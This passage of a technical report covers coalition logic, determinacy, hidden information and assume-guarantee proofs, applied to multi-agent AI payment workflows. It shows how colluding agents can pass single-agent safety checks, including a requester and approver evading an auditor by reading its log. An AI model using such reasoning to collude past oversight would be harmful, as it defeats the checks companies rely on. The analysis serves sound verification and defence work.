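Round 5 adds nothing, so the pair can force a payment from every state except Closed. Repeating the calculation for the other coalitions gives the full picture:

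| Coalition | States from which it can force a payment |
|---|---|
| Requester | Paid |
| Router | Paid |
| Approver | Approval, Paid |
| Requester and router | Paid |
| Router and approver | Routing, Approval, Paid |
| Requester and approver | Start, Routing, Query, Approval, Paid |
| All three | Start, Routing, Query, Approval, Paid |

An inability check at Start gives all three agents the verdict "safe alone". If the query form is broken, so that answering a query also leads to Closed, the verdicts stay the same. But the requester and the approver can no longer force a payment from Start, because the router can send every request to Query. The map does show the change, as a different option at one state.

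The result also depends on where in the process the agent is checked. The approver is safe alone at Start but not at Approval, so a company that tests it only from Start learns little about what it can do once it has received a request.

The calculation takes little computing if the map is available. For games in which one side wins and the other loses, *On Nash-Solvability of Finite Two-Person Tight Vector Game Forms* (Gurvich and Naumova, 2022) describes a version whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the map.

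If the approver could also send a request back to Start, the file might circulate forever. The calculation adds a state only if the coalition can finish in a limited number of steps, so it treats endless circulation as no payment. Gurvich and Naumova instead group together all the states between which the play can circulate, and decide in advance which side wins if the play never leaves that group. The other side then has to force the play out of the group to an ending that it wins.

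Which side should win a game that never ends depends on the requirement. If the company wants no fraudulent payments, a fraudulent request that circulates forever does no harm, but if it wants every genuine invoice paid, a genuine invoice that circulates forever is a failure. Pauly distinguishes a coalition's power to guarantee that the game ends with the result it wants from the weaker power to guarantee that, if the game ends, it ends with that result. Pauly proves that the two powers are the same whenever the game must end.

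The backward calculation also works if agents move at the same time, but the company then has to know what the coalition can force in one step at each state. It can't work this out from what each member can force alone in one step, as it can when agents move in turn.

### Forcing and answering coincide

In the six-state system, the router can keep the money in the account from exactly the states that the backward calculation for the requester and the approver leaves out. Closed is the only such state when the query form works, but when the form is broken, the states are Start, Routing, Query and Closed.

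Every finite turn-based system is determined, in the sense of the previous section. At every state, either coalition C can force the target or the outsiders can prevent it. To see why, suppose the calculation for C has stopped, and take any state outside the resulting set. If a member of C decides there, every option leads to a state outside the set. If an outsider decides there, at least one option does. Otherwise the calculation would have added the state. The outsiders can therefore keep the play outside the set forever, so the target never comes about.

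Determinacy removes the difference between forcing and answering, because a coalition can then force any set of outcomes it can answer into. Suppose a coalition C cannot force the outcome into X. By determinacy, the others have a plan that keeps the outcome out of X whatever C does. C has no successful reply to that plan, so it cannot answer into X either.

In matching pennies, if both players show their coins at once, each has a winning reply to whatever the other shows, but neither can force a win. If the matcher goes first, the mismatcher can force a win with the plan "show the opposite of what I see". That plan beats both faces, so the matcher no longer has a winning reply to every plan the mismatcher could choose. Taking turns makes the power to force a win equal to the power to reply with one, but in this game it gives both to the player who goes second.

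*Solvability of Two-Player Game Forms with Infinite Sets of Strategies* defines a game form as tight when forcing and answering coincide. Gurvich and Naumova give an equivalent test for two players. Each player gets a rule for replying to every possible choice by the other, and each rule has a list of outcomes it can produce. The game form is tight if the two lists share at least one outcome, whichever rules the players use. Matching pennies fails this test because, if the matcher copies the other player's choice and the mismatcher does the opposite, the matcher's list contains only matches and the mismatcher's list contains only mismatches.

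According to *A three-person deterministic graphical game without Nash equilibria* (2016), every finite game with the general structure of chess is tight, even if it has more than two players. This result is about power and does not settle what agents with their own preferences will do. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing plans while the others keep theirs. A finite two-player game form has a Nash equilibrium under all possible preferences exactly when it is tight. This fails with three players, and the 2016 paper gives a turn-based example that is tight but has no equilibrium for some preferences.

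### Which tables come from moves in turn

Sometimes we have only the table of plans and outcomes and want to know whether moves made in turn could have produced it. A table comes from a game tree in which players move in turn and see all earlier moves exactly when it is both tight and rectangular. In a rectangular table, as the previous section explained, mixing combinations of choices that lead to the same outcome always gives that outcome. *Generalizing Gale's theorem on backward induction and domination of strategies* (Gurvich, 2017) states this result, which goes back to Gurvich's earlier work, and *Rectangularity and Tightness* gives the same characterisation.

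The theorem counts every ending of the tree as a separate outcome. The two-step transfer has three endings:

| | Approver: approve if asked | Approver: decline if asked |
|---|---|---|
| **Requester: send request** | paid | declined |
| **Requester: do nothing** | never requested | never requested |

This table is rectangular, because "never requested" fills a whole row and each of the other endings fills one cell. It is also tight, as it has to be if the agents move in turn. Other tables from this report fail one or both conditions:

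| Table | Rectangular? | Tight? |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer in turn, three endings | yes | yes |
| Transfer at once, a separate outcome for each of the four combinations | yes | no |
| Transfer, only "transfer" and "no transfer" | no | yes |
| Matching pennies, only "match" and "mismatch" | no | no |

The simultaneous transfer with four outcomes is not tight because it contains matching pennies. If the requester could see the approver's choice first, it could always make the same choice, but it cannot guarantee this when both choose at once. The transfer with two outcomes does come from moves in turn, but only if "declined" and "never requested" count as the same result. Merging outcomes never destroys tightness, as Gurvich and Naumova point out, so merging cannot turn a game with moves in turn into matching pennies.

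Gurvich adds that if a table is rectangular, it is enough to test tightness for coalitions that contain one agent or leave out just one. With ten agents, this reduces the number of coalitions to test from 1,022 to 20.

The theorem also explains what went wrong with the two-step transfer. In a rectangular table, the powers of single agents determine the powers of every coalition with at least one member. If the company records all three endings, the requester can force {paid, declined} by sending a request, and the approver can force {paid, never requested} by planning to approve. The only outcome in both sets is "paid", so the pair's power to make the payment follows from what each agent can do alone. This inference failed only when the table recorded "declined" and "never requested" as a single outcome.

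This remedy takes a lot of work in larger systems. Two routes to the same result count as separate endings, so a payment on the fast track is a different ending from a payment after a query. The six-state system has six endings. If ten agents each choose between two options in turn, there are 1,024 endings.

### How hard it is to reason about groups

So far, the task has been to find out what groups can do in a given system. A designer may instead start with a list of requirements, such as "the requester cannot force a payment" and "the requester and the approver together can", and need to decide whether any system meets all of them. Pauly measured how hard this is for requirements written in Coalition Logic.

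The results use two standard classes of problems. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one may take very long. A problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with a moderate amount of memory, however long that takes. PSPACE includes everything in NP, and most computer scientists believe that it also includes harder problems. "Complete" means that a problem is as hard as any in its class. For two or more agents, Pauly found the following:

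| Requirements mention | Agents may move at once | Agents move in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Only single agents | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Groups as well | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

Adding requirements about groups makes the task harder if agents may move at the same time, assuming that the two classes differ. It makes no difference at this level if agents move in turn, because Theorem 3.35 translates every requirement about a group into one about its members. The translated requirement can be very long when written out in full, but it repeats the same few parts, so the number of different parts to check stays manageable.

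More surprisingly, requirements about single agents are harder to satisfy when agents move in turn, because simultaneous moves leave the designer more freedom. In a simultaneous step, if an agent must be able to force p and also to force q, the designer can give it a separate choice for each, so p and q never have to be true together. In a turn-based step, an agent who is not deciding can force only what is certain to happen. If that agent must be able to force p, q and a dozen other things, they all have to hold at every possible next state. The designer then has to check whether long combinations of requirements are compatible, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of requirements.

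The same thing happens with groups when agents move simultaneously. The language of groups includes the empty coalition, so it can also express that something will happen whatever anyone does. However many such requirements there are, they must all hold at the next state.

Checking a system that already exists is much easier. Pauly gives a method for testing whether a statement about one-step powers is true of a given system. Its running time is proportional to the size of the system's description times the length of the statement. For statements about what a coalition can eventually achieve, the time grows with the square of the description's size. The description can be very large if many agents move at once, because it has to list what each coalition can force at each state. A turn-based system needs only a list of who decides at each state and where each option leads.

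## Proofs under weaker assumptions: shared resources, chance and hidden information

The theorems so far assume that agents' choices are independent, that every agent always has something it can do, and that all the agents' choices together determine a single result. They also assume that agents know the state of the system and can settle on a joint plan. Groups of AI agents often violate these assumptions. They compete for locks and budgets, their calls to outside services sometimes fail, and each agent sees only part of the system.

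The standard theory can then overstate a group's powers, in which case the group may fail at a task it was supposed to manage. It can also understate them, and the group may then cause harm that a check had ruled out.

### Two agents and one chair

Two agents are in a room with one chair. Either can sit, but not both at once. *A minimal coalition logic* (Li and Ju, 2024) uses this example, among others, to argue that independence is too strong an assumption. It counts an action as available if it is part of at least one combination of actions that can happen, so whether an agent can take an available action may depend on what the others do in the same step.

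Superadditivity then fails:

1. Three combinations are possible: only the first agent sits, only the second sits, or both stand.
2. The first agent's "sit" is part of only one of these combinations, so it guarantees that the first agent has the chair.
3. Likewise, the second agent can force the outcome in which it has the chair.
4. By superadditivity, the pair could force both results at once. But no outcome has both agents in the chair, so the pair cannot.

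Superadditivity can also fail when the two results are compatible. In another of Li and Ju's examples, Adam and Bob are trapped in a laboratory with one gas mask, and a damaged container might leak. Whoever wears the mask survives, and the other may or may not. If neither wears it, both die or both survive. Each man can therefore force his own survival, and both may survive if they are lucky, but the two together cannot force that outcome.

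The same thing happens if two purchasing agents share a budget of $1,000. One can buy computing time and the other a data licence, each for $700. Each purchase works when the company tests it alone, but a project that needs both will get only one, so in this case the standard theory overstates what the group can do.

Shared resources can also make the standard theory understate a group's powers. In the section on simultaneous moves, the requester and the approver could not force a payment because the treasurer could block it. Suppose that paying and blocking both require a lock on the account, which only one side can hold at a time. In Li and Ju's sense, the pair can then force a transfer and the treasurer can force "no transfer", because each action secures its result if it goes ahead. The treasurer's power therefore no longer limits the pair's, and the veto protects the account only if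 no other agent can make it unavailable.

Treating actions as attempts is one way to preserve independence. Both purchasing agents can always submit a request, and the payment software determines which one succeeds. Neither agent can then force its purchase, because the other may get the money. Li and Ju object that this makes every combination of actions available, so "they cannot sit at the same time" no longer describes a limit on what the agents can do. They add that the result of two competing attempts is often not determined. But attempts are a natural way to describe software agents' actions, because an agent controls only whether it sends a request. A fixed priority rule would also determine which request succeeds.

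### A game that has ended and a vase on a tilting table

Li and Ju object to *seriality*, the assumption that someone can always act, because games end. Once somebody has won at rock-paper-scissors, no player has a move, so no coalition can force anything, not even that the outcome falls within the set of all outcomes.

The usual fix is to give every agent one action, "do nothing", which leaves the state unchanged forever. Li and Ju accept that this does not seem to cause a problem. It overstates the agents' powers only in the technical sense that, after the run has ended, they can still "force" the money to stay where it is, and it does not cause any wrongful payment to go unnoticed.

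*Determinism*, the assumption that a complete set of choices has one result, causes more trouble. Li and Ju take an example from Marek Sergot in which an agent can raise or lower one end of a table with a vase on it. Tilting the table may topple the vase, and a toppled vase may break. The vase is not guaranteed to stay whole, but the agent cannot force it to break either. This contradicts the maximality condition, by which all the agents together can force any outcome that is not ruled out. The standard theory therefore overstates what the agent can guarantee.

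A common reply is to add nature as another player, whose choice determines whether the vase breaks. Li and Ju object, using another of Sergot's examples, that if somebody throws a vase out of a window and it breaks, it seems strange to think that nature did something to contribute. This is a fair point about responsibility, but it does not affect the mathematics. Adding nature leaves the real agents' powers unchanged, as does adding the "decider" that Goranko and colleagues introduce into a game. Maximality then applies to the real agents and nature together.

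Chance also weakens the inability check. Suppose the bank's connection fails once in a hundred attempts. If the requester and the approver both choose "go", the money leaves 99 times out of 100, yet the pair passes the check because the occasional failure means they cannot force a transfer. The company should instead ask whether any joint choice by the pair could result in a wrongful transfer, and how likely that transfer is.

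### Eight logics

Keeping or dropping each of the three assumptions gives eight combinations, and each has its own logic. All eight share some laws. No coalition can force the impossible, a coalition that can force a set can also force any larger set, and a larger coalition can force whatever a smaller one within it can. Each assumption adds one more law:

| Assumption | Law it adds | Where it fails |
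|---|---|---|
| Seriality | every coalition can force the set of all outcomes | a game that has ended |
| Independence | superadditivity | two agents and one chair |
| Determinism | if C can force "p or q", then C can force p, or all the agents together can force q | the vase on the tilting table |

The law for determinism holds because C's joint choice either guarantees p or leaves open some combination of everyone's choices that leads to q. If each combination has only one result, all the agents together can force q by choosing the combination that leads to it.

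Dropping all three assumptions gives Li and Ju's Minimal Coalition Logic, and keeping all three gives Pauly's Coalition Logic. The six logics that keep one or two of them are useful because the assumptions are often reasonable. Li and Ju (2024) point out in *Completeness of coalition logics with seriality, independence of agents, or determinism* that seriality holds if agents can always do nothing, independence holds if actions are attempts, and determinism holds, at least on a large scale, if nature is a player.

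The same paper proves that each list of laws is complete, meaning that every statement in the language that is true in all systems of the relevant kind follows from the list. The proof reduces each statement to simpler ones until no claims about forcing remain. With independence, the proof can combine claims about several coalitions that share no members. Without independence, it can use a claim about only one coalition at a time, apart from claims about the empty coalition.

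### Which tables are possible now

Pauly's theorem identifies which tables of powers can come from a game when all three assumptions hold. *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over two-agent general concurrent game frames* (Chen, Ju and Ågotnes, 2026) proves a theorem of this kind for each of the eight combinations of these assumptions, in games with exactly two agents. The theorems cover both what a coalition can force and its actual powers, which are the exact sets of outcomes that its joint choices leave possible.

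For actual powers, the table must meet four basic conditions:

- The empty coalition has at most one actual power.
- No coalition has the empty set as an actual power.
- Every actual power of a larger coalition lies inside some actual power of each smaller coalition within it.
- Every actual power of a smaller coalition is a union of actual powers of each larger coalition that contains it.

Independence also requires that if one agent has the actual power X and the other has Y, the pair has an actual power contained in both X and Y. A shared outcome is not enough. In the gas-mask example, if we record only who survives, Adam's and Bob's sets share the outcome "both survive", but no joint choice guarantees it.

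With three agents, a table can meet all four basic conditions and still not come from any game. The powers of the coalition of agents 1 and 2 must be compatible with those of the coalition of agents 2 and 3, because both depend on what agent 2 chooses. The four conditions do not guarantee this, because they compare a coalition only with coalitions that it contains or that contain it.

*Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames* extends the results to any finite number of agents. In the four cases that do not assume independence, simple conditions are enough to characterize what coalitions can force, but the conditions for actual powers have to refer to whole profiles, which list one actual power for every coalition. The paper also characterizes actual powers in all eight cases, but only by using abstract labels for complete combinations of choices,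 which comes close to writing out the game again.

Under the conditions for systems without independence, one can infer very little about what a group can force from what each agent can force alone. A group can force whatever any one of its members can force. In some systems it can force nothing more, and in others with the same single-agent powers it can force every possible outcome. The powers of agents outside the group do not limit what the group can force.

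Recording the outcomes in more detail helps here, as it did for simultaneous moves. *Seven kinds of equivalent models for generalized coalition logics* (Chen and Ju, 2025) describes a ship lock in which Adam controls the front door and Bob the back door, but both doors cannot be open at once. If both doors are closed and Adam opens his, the only possible result is "front open, back closed". If Bob opens his instead, the only possible result is "front closed, back open". The two actions have no possible result in common, which shows that the two men cannot both open their doors.

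In general, if each agent controls a separate part of the state, the overlap of the members' sets gives the exact result of their joint choice, even if some choices conflict. Chen and Ju also prove that considering only systems where members' sets combine this way adds no new laws to any of the eight logics.

### Agreeing on a plan and knowing the state

Even if all three assumptions hold, a group may have a winning plan and still fail. Suppose two agents have to save their halves of a report in the same folder, A or B. The pair can force a match, because both agents can choose A or both can choose B. But if they have no agreed convention and cannot send messages, neither has a reason to prefer one folder, and if they pick at random they match only half the time. This problem does not arise in the coordinated attack, because only one plan wins.

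AI agents can sometimes solve the problem without communicating. Two copies of the same program with the same input and no randomness will choose the same folder. For the same reason, they will fail if the task requires different folders.

Agents also may not know the state. Suppose an approver can release a payment only by entering today's code, which is 1 or 2, and a wrong code cancels the payment.

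| | Today's code is 1 | Today's code is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Enter 1** | paid | cancelled |
| **Enter 2** | cancelled | paid |

In either state, some action releases the payment, so by the standard definition the approver can always force the payment. But if the approver cannot see the code, no rule it can follow will release the payment in both states.

A strategy is *uniform* if the agent makes the same choice whenever it has seen the same things. For an agent without memory, this means the same choice in any two states that look alike to it. For an agent with perfect memory, it means the same choice after any two histories that look alike. With uniform strategies, there is a difference between knowing that one can win and knowing how:

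- knows that it can force X: for every state that looks like the current one, there is a strategy that leads into X
- knows how to force X: there is a uniform strategy that, for every state that looks like the current one, leads into X

The difference is the order of "there is" and "for every", as it was between forcing and answering. The approver knows that it can release the payment, but not how.

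A group has *know-how* if one joint plan works in every state that the group considers possible, and each member's part uses only what that member observes. The states a group considers possible depend on whether its members can share information. Suppose the requester knows today's code but only the approver can enter it. The two agents know how to release the payment if we pool what they know, but if they cannot communicate, the approver cannot tell which code to enter. Letting the requester send one message gives the pair the practical ability to release the payment without changing anyone's permissions over the account.

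Every uniform strategy is also a strategy in the standard sense, so when information is hidden, the standard theory can overstate what a group can force but cannot understate it. A finding that a group cannot force an outcome therefore still holds, but a finding that a group can prevent one may not. For example, an approver can always block fake invoices by declining every invoice, but it can block them while paying genuine ones only if it can tell the two apart.

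### Checking systems with hidden information

Hidden information also makes it harder to compute what a group can do. The results below, which Jamroga's book covers, are about whether a group in a finite system can bring something about or keep something true.

| What agents see | What they remember | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | nothing, or everything | time polynomial in the size of the map |
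| Only their own observations | nothing | a polynomial number of calls to a solver for NP problems, and as hard as any problem of that kind |
| Only their own observations | everything | undecidable for groups |

If agents see the whole state, the backward calculation from the previous section can pick the best option at each state separately, and agents can't achieve any more by remembering the past. If some information is hidden, an agent must make the same choice in all states that look the same to it. A strategy that meets this condition is called uniform. One method is to guess a complete uniform strategy and then check whether it works.

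"Undecidable" means that no program can give the right answer for every system, however long it runs. Alur and colleagues credit this result to Mihalis Yannakakis. The proof works by building a game that two agents can win only if their private histories together describe a correct computation by some machine. A method for deciding who wins could then also decide whether any given machine runs forever, which no program can do.

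For a single agent with perfect memory, the problem is decidable. A program can track the set of states the agent might be in, but a system with n states has up to 2ⁿ such sets, so this can take exponential time. Limiting the agents' memory or the number of steps makes the problem decidable for groups too. The undecidability result does not strictly apply to language-model agents whose only memory is the limited amount of text they can read at once, but there are still far too many possible texts for a program to try every strategy.

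### Seeing some choices first

An agent with access to a shared log may see some of the others' choices before making its own. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Dependent Strategies* (Newman, Gerding and colleagues, 2026) extends alternating-time temporal logic to such cases. Every statement about what a coalition can achieve includes an order of the agents, and at each step an agent sees the choices of everyone before it in that order.

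Suppose a dishonest requester and approver want to send money through one of two banks, and an auditor can inspect only one. The requester submits the payment and the approver picks the bank. Whether the pair can force an uninspected payment depends on the order:

| Order | Can the pair force it? |
|---|---|
| Requester, approver, auditor | no |
| Approver, auditor, requester | no |
| Requester, auditor, approver | yes |
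| Auditor, requester, approver | yes |

The approver has to see the auditor's choice, but it makes no difference whether the requester does. You can work out a coalition's power by going through the order and writing "there is a choice" for each member and "for every choice" for each outsider. The result is the definition of "can force" if the whole coalition comes first, and of "can answer" if the whole coalition comes last. Mixed orders fall between the two. Newman and colleagues show that a coalition never loses power if its members move later relative to the outsiders.

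The logic is therefore between simultaneous and turn-based play. Within a step, the agents choose one after another, and for any fixed order, exactly one side can secure its goal, as in a finite turn-based system. But several agents can have real choices that together produce the next state, whereas in a turn-based system one agent alone chooses the next state at each step. Each statement specifies the order, so we can ask about different orders in the same system.

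The standard theory for simultaneous moves understates a coalition's power when one of its members can see outsiders' choices. In the auditor example, the pair passes a check that assumes simultaneous moves and tests whether the pair is unable to send the money uninspected. But the pair can do so if the approver can read the auditor's log. Letting the auditor see the pair's choices doesn't change what the pair can force, because "can force" already requires a plan that works against every reply.

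Newman and colleagues show that the order of moves makes no difference in determined games, such as the live and frozen accounts from Pauly's proof. Each agent alone therefore has the same powers in both accounts under every order, while the pair's powers still differ. Checking each agent separately misses this difference even when agents can see each other's moves.

For the kinds of goal this logic can express, seeing the earlier agents' current choices is also as useful as knowing their complete strategies. Giving an agent another agent's full decision rule can therefore be as risky as showing it the other agent's moves, if the rule involves no randomness.

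Checking these statements takes polynomial time if the map lists every transition, but it is PSPACE-complete if the map instead uses a compact rule to compute the next state. The problem becomes easier if the order can switch between members and outsiders only a limited number of times.

### Strategies that an agent has reason to use

A group may know how to do something and still have no reason to do it. *Rational Capability in Concurrent Games* (Li, Lorini and Mittelmann, 2025) adds preferences to the standard model and excludes *dominated* strategies. A strategy is dominated if the agent has another one that gives a result it strictly prefers, whatever the others do. A coalition has a *rational capability* if it can force a result with a joint strategy in which no member's part is dominated.

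In their example, two vehicles approach a crossing, and each can move or wait. They crash if both move. Each vehicle prefers crossing to waiting and waiting to crashing. Waiting is a rational strategy for avoiding a crash in the next step, but no rational strategy guarantees that a vehicle will eventually cross, because the other vehicle may move whenever it does.

Superadditivity still holds for rational capability. Each member's strategy is judged separately, so two coalitions can combine undominated strategies without making any of them dominated. Maximality fails in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating is dominated for each player, so the two have no rational capability for mutual cooperation. The standard theory therefore overstates what agents who avoid dominated strategies can be expected to achieve together.

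However, rational capability is a poor basis for a safety check, because dominance excludes so few strategies. Suppose the requester and the approver both dislike fraudulent transfers. If the requester chooses "go", "decline" is better for the approver than "go". If the requester chooses "decline", the money stays whatever the approver does. "Decline" is better in only one of the two cases, so "go" is not dominated. The same holds for the requester, so the pair has a rational capability to make a fraudulent transfer that neither wants.

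## Proving a system safe from proofs about its agents

A group of agents may be able to cause a harm even if each member passes a check that it can't cause that harm alone. But if each agent meets its own requirement whatever the others do, the whole system meets all of those requirements. When each agent's guarantee holds only if other agents behave in certain ways, the guarantees can sometimes still be combined into one for the whole system. This depends on which agents rely on each other and on whether one can react to another within the same step.

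### Why unconditional guarantees add up

Suppose agent 1 follows a strategy that keeps requirement R₁ whatever the other agents do, agent 2 follows one that keeps R₂, and so on. Take any run of the whole system:

1. In this run, agent 1 follows its strategy and the other agents do something.
2. Agent 1's strategy keeps R₁ whatever the others do, so the run meets R₁.
3. The same argument applies to every other agent, so the run meets all the requirements.

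The proof works whether agents move at the same time or in turn, and whether or not they share resources or hide information from each other. It also covers requirements that something good eventually happens. The only condition is that any single run either meets a requirement or breaks it.

In the transfer example, suppose the company has verified that the approver always declines. The money leaves only if both agents choose "go", so it stays in the account in every run, even if an attacker controls the requester. The company therefore does not have to check the requester.

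*Reasoning about Composition Using Property Transformers and Their Conjugates* (Charpentier and Chandy, 2000) classifies properties by how they carry over from components to the system they form. A property is *existential* if a system has it whenever at least one component has it, and *universal* if a system has it whenever all its components do. The paper's running example is a bag of coloured balls, where combining two systems means emptying both into one bag. "Contains a blue ball" is existential, and "contains no blue ball" is universal. Being unable to make a transfer is neither when one agent must request the transfer and another must approve it, because the two can make it together although neither can alone.

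They also ask what one has to prove about a component to be sure that every system containing it has a given property. There is always a weakest sufficient condition. If the component is an approver and the property is "no transfer", the condition is that the approver never chooses "go". Nothing weaker is enough, because if the approver chooses "go" in response to even one strange message, some possible requester sends that message and asks for a transfer at the same time.

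There is not always a single weakest condition that keeps a system safe when imposed on every agent. The company can prevent transfers either by banning requesters that ever choose "go" or by banning approvers that ever do. But a rule that lets each agent pick which ban to obey would admit a requester and an approver that both choose "go", since each obeys the ban aimed at the other. So a company deciding what standard every agent should meet may find several that work, none of them less demanding than all the others.

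All of this depends on the bank's rule staying the same. If the company gives a second agent the right to approve payments, the first approver still always declines, but the money can now leave without its approval.

### How often so strong a guarantee is available

An agent that declines every payment request is easy to verify, but a company that has to pay its bills can't use it. Which guarantees can one agent give on its own?

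| Requirement | Can one agent guarantee it? |
|---|---|
| No money leaves the account | Yes, either agent, by always declining |
| No payment on a fake invoice | Yes, either agent, if it can tell fake invoices from genuine ones |
| Every genuine invoice gets paid | No, because the other agent can decline |

The same pattern appears in *reactive synthesis*, the automatic construction of programs that meet a formal specification. Finkbeiner and Passing (2022), in *Synthesizing Dominant Strategies for Liveness (Full Version)*, report that strategies that meet the specification in every situation "rarely exist" for the separate processes of a distributed system, because the processes usually have to cooperate. Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, make the same point with a circuit designed for inputs of 0 and 1, which may produce nonsense if an input wire carries a voltage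 halfway between them. Any useful description of the circuit therefore has to exclude such inputs.

One response is to require only that each agent do its best. Finkbeiner and Passing call a process's strategy *dominant* if it breaks the specification only in situations where every other strategy for that process would have broken it too. (Dominance here concerns meeting a specification, not preferences as in the previous section.) If two processes each follow a dominant strategy for the same safety property, their combined strategy is also dominant, so the pair satisfies the property in every situation where some joint strategy could have.

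Best-effort strategies can fail together when the requirement is that something eventually happens. Suppose two processes must each eventually send a message, and each waits for the other to go first. Waiting is dominant because it never does worse than sending first. If the other process never sends its message, the joint requirement fails anyway, and if it does, the waiting process then sends its own. But if both wait, neither ever sends a message, although both could have done so at the start.

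To fix this, Finkbeiner and Passing compare how soon strategies make progress as well as whether they succeed. For many requirements that something eventually happens, their *delay-dominant* strategies for separate agents combine into a delay-dominant strategy for the whole system. Some specifications that a system could meet have no such strategy, though in Finkbeiner and Passing's experience this is rare.

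### Guarantees that depend on the other agents

The more common response is to write down what each agent needs from the others. *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (Misra and Chandy, 1981) did this for programs that communicate only by messages, giving each program a pair of assertions, an assumption and a guarantee. *A Proof Technique for Rely/Guarantee Properties* (Stark, 1986) restates the pair as meaning that the guarantee holds before any message has passed, and that afterwards, if the assumption held at every earlier point, the guarantee holds up to and including the present one.

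*Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (Jones, 1983) introduced "rely-conditions" and "guarantee-conditions" for programs that share memory and can overwrite each other's data. Earlier methods proved each finished program correct and then checked that the proofs did not interfere. Jones objected that this last check might expose a mistaken assumption after a lot of work had been based on it. If developers write the conditions down first, they can develop each program from its own specification.

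The simplest assume-guarantee rule has two premises. In the transfer example, let A be "every request carries a genuine invoice" and P be "no payment goes out on a fake invoice":

- the approver keeps P in any system where the other agents satisfy A
- the requester satisfies A
- therefore the two agents together keep P

*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves a rule of this form by contradiction. Suppose some run of the pair breaks P. The requester's part of that run is something the requester can do, so it satisfies A. The approver has then broken P alongside behaviour that satisfies A, which the first premise rules out.

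The paper also proves the converse, that if the system is safe, some assumption A makes the rule work. The proof takes A to be a complete description of the requester, which saves no effort, so the rule helps only if a much simpler A will do. In *Compositional Synthesis of Modular Systems (Full Version)* (2021), each process publishes a certificate, a description of its behaviour that the others can rely on. The method clearly outperformed other synthesis tools on problems where the processes need to know little about each other.

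Abadi and Lamport give an example in which the proof about one process needs only one fact about the other. Two processes compute the greatest common divisor of 233,344 and 233,577,899, held in variables a and b. The first subtracts b from a whenever a is larger, and the second subtracts a from b whenever b is larger. A realistic version of the first process reads b, compares it with a, and then subtracts. If b changed in between, the process would subtract an outdated value, so it is correct only if b does not change while a is larger. The second process meets this condition because it changes b only when b is larger.

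### When the assumptions form a circle

In the divisor example, each process also relies on the other. To see when such an argument is valid, take two variables that start at 0. Agent 1 controls x and agent 2 controls y, and they give these guarantees:

- x stays 0 if y does
- y stays 0 if x does

Abadi and Lamport consider a pair of processes that keep these guarantees by copying. One repeatedly sets x to the current value of y, and the other sets y to the current value of x. Both variables stay 0, although inferring this from the two guarantees looks circular because each relies on the other.

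The conclusion holds for any two agents if each guarantee outlasts its assumption by one step:

- if y has been 0 up to step n, then x is 0 up to step n + 1
- if x has been 0 up to step n, then y is 0 up to step n + 1

The proof is by induction. Both variables are 0 at step 0. If both have been 0 up to step n, the first guarantee implies that x is 0 at step n + 1, and the second implies the same for y. So both are 0 at every step. Neither agent can be the first to make its variable nonzero, because its guarantee keeps that variable at 0 as long as the other agent's variable has been 0.

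The argument fails without the delay. Suppose one agent guarantees only that x is 0 at any step where y is 0, and the other guarantees only that y is 0 at any step where x is 0. If both variables become 1 in the same step, neither agent has broken its guarantee. Two spreadsheet cells that each copy the other have the same problem, because they are consistent whether both are 0 or both are 1.

Abadi and Lamport (1994), in *Open Systems in TLA*, compare three ways to write a conditional guarantee:

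| Agent 1's guarantee | When x may become 1 | If agent 2's guarantee has the same form, must both stay 0? |
|---|---|---|
| If y stays 0 forever, so does x | At any time, if y becomes 1 at some point | No |
| x stays 0 at least as long as y | In the same step as y, or later | No |
| x stays 0 at least one step longer than y | Only after y | Yes |

They adopt the third form and argue that it does not limit the builder of a component in practice, because no real component could use the extra freedom the other two allow. To use the freedom in the first form, a component would have to predict that its environment will later break the assumption, and to use the freedom in the second, it would have to react instantaneously. The argument about prediction is weaker for AI agents, since an agent with a copy of another agent's program may be able to predict what the other will do, which is a reason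 to write contracts between such agents in the third form.

Whether the second form is good enough depends on whether agents can act at the same time. In a turn-based system, only one agent acts in each step, so x and y cannot both become 1 in the same step. Abadi and Lamport prove that the second and third forms are equivalent whenever no single step can break both the assumption and the guarantee.

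If the agents move simultaneously, an agent that has seen only zeros has to choose 0, because the other agent might also choose 0. So the circular argument is valid too. It fails only if each agent's choice depends on the other's choice in the same step, for example if software accepts any pair of choices that satisfies both agents' rules.

For larger networks, Misra and Chandy's theorem reduces the proof to two conditions, in Stark's restatement:

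1. The components' guarantees together imply the guarantee for the whole network.
2. The network's assumption about the outside world, together with the components' guarantees, implies every component's assumption.

The second condition lets the components rely on each other in a circle. According to Abadi and Lamport, this was the first theorem they knew of that could handle such circles for safety properties. Their own version also covers guarantees that something will eventually happen, provided that the assumptions are safety properties. As of 1994, they had applied it only to toy examples and expected most practical work to start from one complete system and divide it into parts.

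### Promises that wait for each other

Now change the guarantees to promises:

- x eventually becomes 1 if y does
- y eventually becomes 1 if x does

The copying processes keep both promises, yet both variables stay 0 forever, since they start at 0 and each process copies the other. The delay does not help, because the proof for safety properties depends on finding the first agent to break its guarantee, and here there is no first moment at which either promise fails. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission".

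The transfer example can stall in the same way. Suppose the requester submits an invoice only after the approver confirms that it is ready, and the approver confirms only after it receives an invoice. Each agent does its part if the other does, but neither can go first, so no bill gets paid.

Stark gives a rule that excludes this. For each pair of agents, write down what the first provides to the second. Then show that in every run, every circle of agents who depend on each other contains at least one such condition that actually holds. To see why this is enough, suppose the system as a whole fails to deliver what it promised:

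1. Some agent failed to provide what it should have.
2. That agent keeps its conditional guarantee, so it must have lacked something that it relied on.
3. The outside world did its part, so another agent failed to provide it.
4. Repeating this leads from agent to agent. There are finitely many agents, so it eventually returns to one already visited.

This gives a circle in which every condition failed, which contradicts what we showed. Stark applies the rule to a ring of processes that pass around a single token, where no process should wait forever for its turn. In the payment example, it is enough for the approver to confirm that it is ready without waiting for an invoice.

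A deadline can also remove the circularity. Suppose x and y must both become 1 by step 10, and each agent's guarantee must hold for one step longer than its assumption does. At step 9, y has not yet missed its deadline, so agent 1's assumption still holds and agent 1 must set x to 1 by step 10. By the same reasoning, agent 2 must set y to 1 by step 10. The copying processes do not satisfy these guarantees, which require each agent to act before it has seen the other act.

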